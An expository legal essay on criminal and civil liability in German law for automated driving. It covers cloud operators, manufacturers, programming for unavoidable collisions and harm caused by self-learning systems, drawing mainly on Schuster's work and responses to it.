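The network operator only carried the message and is exempt under both the old and the new rules. Schuster would probably treat the operator differently if it knew a customer was spreading malicious software. Some scholars deny any duty to act even then, but he sees good reasons for one.

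Since July 2015, providers have also had to protect their own equipment against attacks, as far as this is technically possible and economically reasonable. That duty is now in section 19 of a separate German act on data protection in digital services. Schuster suggests that courts could use the duty to decide whether a provider was negligent, but he doubts that they could blame the provider for every distant crash, especially one that a hacker caused on purpose. The network's managers therefore seem unlikely to be convicted unless they left an obvious security hole open.

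If Schuster is right, the cloud operator has no exemption, but its staff are not automatically guilty. Prosecutors still have to show which precaution would have prevented the death, such as waiting for a second car to confirm the lorry. Schuster allows operators to rely on carefully chosen employees and suppliers, and he accepts that rare errors are unavoidable in a mass service.

The main issue for the manufacturer is whether its engineers should have let an unconfirmed warning trigger hard braking. If the car's radar showed a clear lane, a careful engineer would probably have designed the car to slow down gently and check. But warnings are most useful where the radar can't detect hazards. Schuster thinks future cars may rely on outside data to some extent, even for safety. Valerius adds that following industry guidelines is only an indication of sufficient care, because guidelines can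 lag behind the technology.

The person in the braking car is the least likely to be convicted. Schuster would generally rule out liability for people in fully automated cars, since they control nothing and merely switching on an approved vehicle isn't negligent. This reasoning doesn't cover drivers who still have to supervise the car. Citing press reports of drivers whose satnavs directed them into the Rhine at a ferry landing, he notes that a driver may not trust such a device blindly. But in this case, even an attentive driver could hardly have prevented the sudden braking.

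Civil law is much more favorable to victims. The keeper of the braking car is liable without fault, and the keeper's insurer must pay. If the car came with a support contract, the buyer could also hold the cloud operator responsible for its helpers' mistakes. Schuster considers counting other drivers as helpers, because the operator uses their cars' sensors.

In the chapter, Schuster thought that strict product liability did not cover cloud data, since the German statute applied only to movable things and electricity. Since then, a new EU directive has changed the law to count software as a product and to cover digital services built into a product. Its examples include traffic data for a navigation system. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

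Gless and Janal (2016) ask whether automated driving is a reason to change or supplement the traditional ways of assigning responsibility for accidents. In the case of providers, Schuster largely sees no such reason. He calls the existing law "surprisingly well" prepared, but says that much of his analysis is speculative because he expected connected driving to take several decades to become common.

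### Manufacturers and the unsigned information sheet

According to the University of Würzburg's 2019 information sheet on software faults for local companies, punishment requires human misconduct, so neither software nor hardware can be guilty, and criminal law has no equivalent of the manufacturer's strict liability in civil law.

The sheet is unsigned, so it is not safe evidence of Schuster's views, but he makes all three points under his own name in the 2017 chapter on collisions. One sentence in the sheet limits the responsibility of the person behind the system to what they can "master and control". It is nearly identical to a sentence in that chapter, so either Schuster helped with the sheet or its author had read him closely.

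In the chapter, Schuster considers punishing machines. He mentions a church court's proceedings against cockchafer grubs in Bern in 1478 and 1479, and a wolf that the people of Ansbach hanged in 1685. Modern equivalents might be fines paid from a fund attached to each car, or destroying or reprogramming a car after a serious malfunction. He rejects the idea because a computer cannot form a will of its own or experience a penalty as something bad.

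That leaves the people who design, build and sell the system. According to the University of Würzburg's sheet, they will rarely have acted with intent, since companies want to sell a good product. They may have acted with intent if they kept selling a car with a defect they knew was dangerous, or failed to recall it.

Most cases will therefore be about negligence. The duties are broadly those of civil product liability: to design and build the product safely, give proper instructions, watch how it performs and recall it if necessary. In its 1990 leather spray judgment, the BGH saw good reasons to apply the same duties in both fields. The sheet is more cautious and suggests that civil courts can demand more care than criminal courts, because companies can insure against damages but not against prison.

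It also warns against judging with hindsight, since programming errors are almost unavoidable in complex software. If a product's benefits are large enough for society to tolerate some harm, selling it is a "permitted risk" and not negligent. In return, manufacturers have to keep monitoring their products and act on new dangers. They may have to provide a free software update, and must in any case fix a known fault before delivering new systems. A public warning is more difficult than with an ordinary defect, because it can show hackers where to attack.

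### Programming for unavoidable collisions

If developers program a car to hit a cyclist rather than a group of children when it cannot avoid both, prosecutors could accuse them of intentional manslaughter. Schuster warns that no programmer would accept this risk and that criminal law could become an obstacle to innovation. He says that his task is to take the side of the new technology, so the chapter is partly advocacy.

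The chapter replies to Jan Joerden, who applies a classic case to self-driving cars. A train is about to kill many passengers, and a railway worker can divert it onto a track where it will kill a few workmen instead. German law forbids diverting the train. According to Schuster, Joerden concludes that the car should, when in doubt, keep going and kill whoever is in front of it.

Schuster finds three principles behind the ban on diverting the train:

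- All human lives have equal rank, and nobody may add them up.
- A person who is already safe has a stronger position than one who merely hopes for rescue.
- Killing someone is worse than letting someone die.

He keeps the rule on equal rank but argues that the other two don't fit a programmer. When developers write the software, nobody is standing safely on a side track yet, and the same person might later be the lone pedestrian or part of the group that the car avoids. Developers also can't just let things happen, because "brake without steering" is a command too, and in a bend it isn't clear what "straight ahead" means.

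A driver who swerves into a crowd to save their own life acts unlawfully, but the law excuses them because of the extreme pressure. Joerden and Schuster agree that developers can't rely on this defence, because they aren't under that pressure when they program the car.

Schuster therefore suggests treating the problem as a conflict of duties. Someone who can save only one of two drowning people may choose, because the law doesn't require the impossible. He also compares the problem to organ allocation. In 2015, 1,233 patients were waiting for a liver and only 730 livers were available, yet nobody would prosecute the doctors who wrote the allocation rules.

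But those doctors fail to save people, while the car kills someone. The developer faces several prohibitions on killing, and the 18th-century philosopher Christian Wolff held that prohibitions never conflict, since a person can obey all of them by doing nothing. Schuster offers a counterexample from the crush at the 2010 Love Parade, a music festival in Duisburg. Someone the crowd pushes forward may have to step on one fallen person or another.

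Schuster admits that a programmer, unlike someone in that crowd, could refuse the job. He replies that about 3,000 people would then still die on the roads each year, or foreign companies would develop the technology. This is a good reason to change the law, but it does little to show that the duties conflict, and Schuster leaves the point open.

His other, stronger proposal is that if the software lowers everyone's risk of dying, the developer has arguably not created a danger the law disapproves of, even if the car later kills someone. Schuster borrows a comparison with vaccination from the philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin. A vaccine may seriously harm a few people, but beforehand each person's chances were better with it than without it.

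This argument works only if the risk falls for everyone. Under a rule that protects larger groups, people who usually cycle alone gain less than people who travel together. They might even be worse off than with an equally safe car that chooses at random. Schuster also expects manufacturers to want some preference for the car's occupants, and says this would help sales. Such a preference would shift risk onto people outside the car and weaken his best argument.

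Mitsch (2018), in *Probleme der Kollisionsfälle beim autonomen Fahren*, cites a 2017 journal article by Schuster but argues that the wider debate treats the defence of necessity only in fragments. In his view, scholars concentrate on whether one interest clearly outweighs another and hardly discuss whether there is a present danger that cannot be averted in another way. This is only partly true of Schuster, who stresses that developers program for strangers in an emergency that may never happen. But he uses this point to deny that the developer is responsible for any resulting death, and doesn't work through the defence itself. Mitsch also asks when the car's forward movement would count as the start of an attempted crime, a problem for anyone who treats the programming as intentional killing.

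German policy has since settled some of this. In 2017 a federal ethics commission, with Hilgendorf among its members, rejected offsetting victims against each other but thought it could be justifiable to program cars to reduce the number of injuries. It also said that those who create the traffic risk must not sacrifice bystanders, which counts against favouring a car's occupants. Since 2021 the Road Traffic Act has required autonomous cars to put human life first and has forbidden them to weigh lives by personal characteristics. This probably rules out the special protection for children that Schuster considered. The Act has no rule on whether a car may choose to save the larger group.

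### When a self-learning system causes harm

A car that learns from data may do something that none of its developers intended or could have predicted. The driver wasn't in control, each engineer worked carefully on a small part, and the machine can't be guilty. Critics can object that no one can then be held criminally responsible for a death, even though a careless human driver would have been put on trial for it.

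Valerius accepts this result in some cases. In his chapter in Hilgendorf's volume, he notes that people often want to find a culprit, but argues that some accidents are simply misfortunes, for example when a child runs out from between parked cars. His argument is convincing in the child's case, since no car could have detected the child in time, but less so when a learning system causes the accident, because a company chose to sell that system.

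It is better to look at the company's earlier decisions. Engineers may not be able to predict a particular error, but they know that a learning system can make unexpected ones. They can test it, limit what it may do alone and stop it from changing its behaviour after approval. If they skip such precautions, they may be negligent even if they didn't foresee the exact accident. Because the company must also monitor its products, it can't plead ignorance for long after the first reports of problems.

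This narrows the gap but does not close it, because the first victim of a carefully tested system may still die without anyone having committed a crime. Schuster's insistence that there is no punishment without guilt leads to the same result. It seems right, since convicting a careful engineer would not make the next car safer. The University of Würzburg's sheet is less consistent. According to the sheet, compensation is not enough for serious injuries, partly because companies can include damages in their prices, but its idea of permitted risk would leave some families with only compensation.

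Fines on companies could help, but German law allows them only if a manager has committed an offence. The sheet mentions that a government plan for penalties of up to 5 or 10 per cent of annual turnover failed in 2021.

Scholars are still working on the problem. Hohenleitner (2024), in *Die strafrechtliche Verantwortung der Hersteller automatisierter und autonomer Fahrzeuge*, discusses self-learning systems among the limits on a manufacturer's liability. According to the outline from Duncker & Humblot, Hohenleitner, like Schuster, starts from the worry that criminal law could hold back autonomous cars, and devotes a part of the book to what lawmakers should do.

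Legal scholars still discuss the idea that machines themselves can be responsible. According to Spilgies (2026), in *Buchbesprechung Quarck, Künstliche Intelligenz in der Strafrechtsdogmatik*, Quarck's book has 53 pages on human responsibility for AI and its "diffusion" among many people, and 90 on the responsibility of AI itself. Schuster dismissed the responsibility of AI in a paragraph. The extra attention doesn't prove him wrong, because a more capable system still isn't necessarily able to suffer a punishment.

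Lawmakers could instead make it a crime for companies' staff to sell an unsafe autonomous system, even if nobody gets hurt. Valerius points out that Germany has such offences for food and medicines but, as far as he can see, none for making vehicles. Prosecutors would then not have to link a particular death to a particular mistake, but would still have to prove that someone had been careless.
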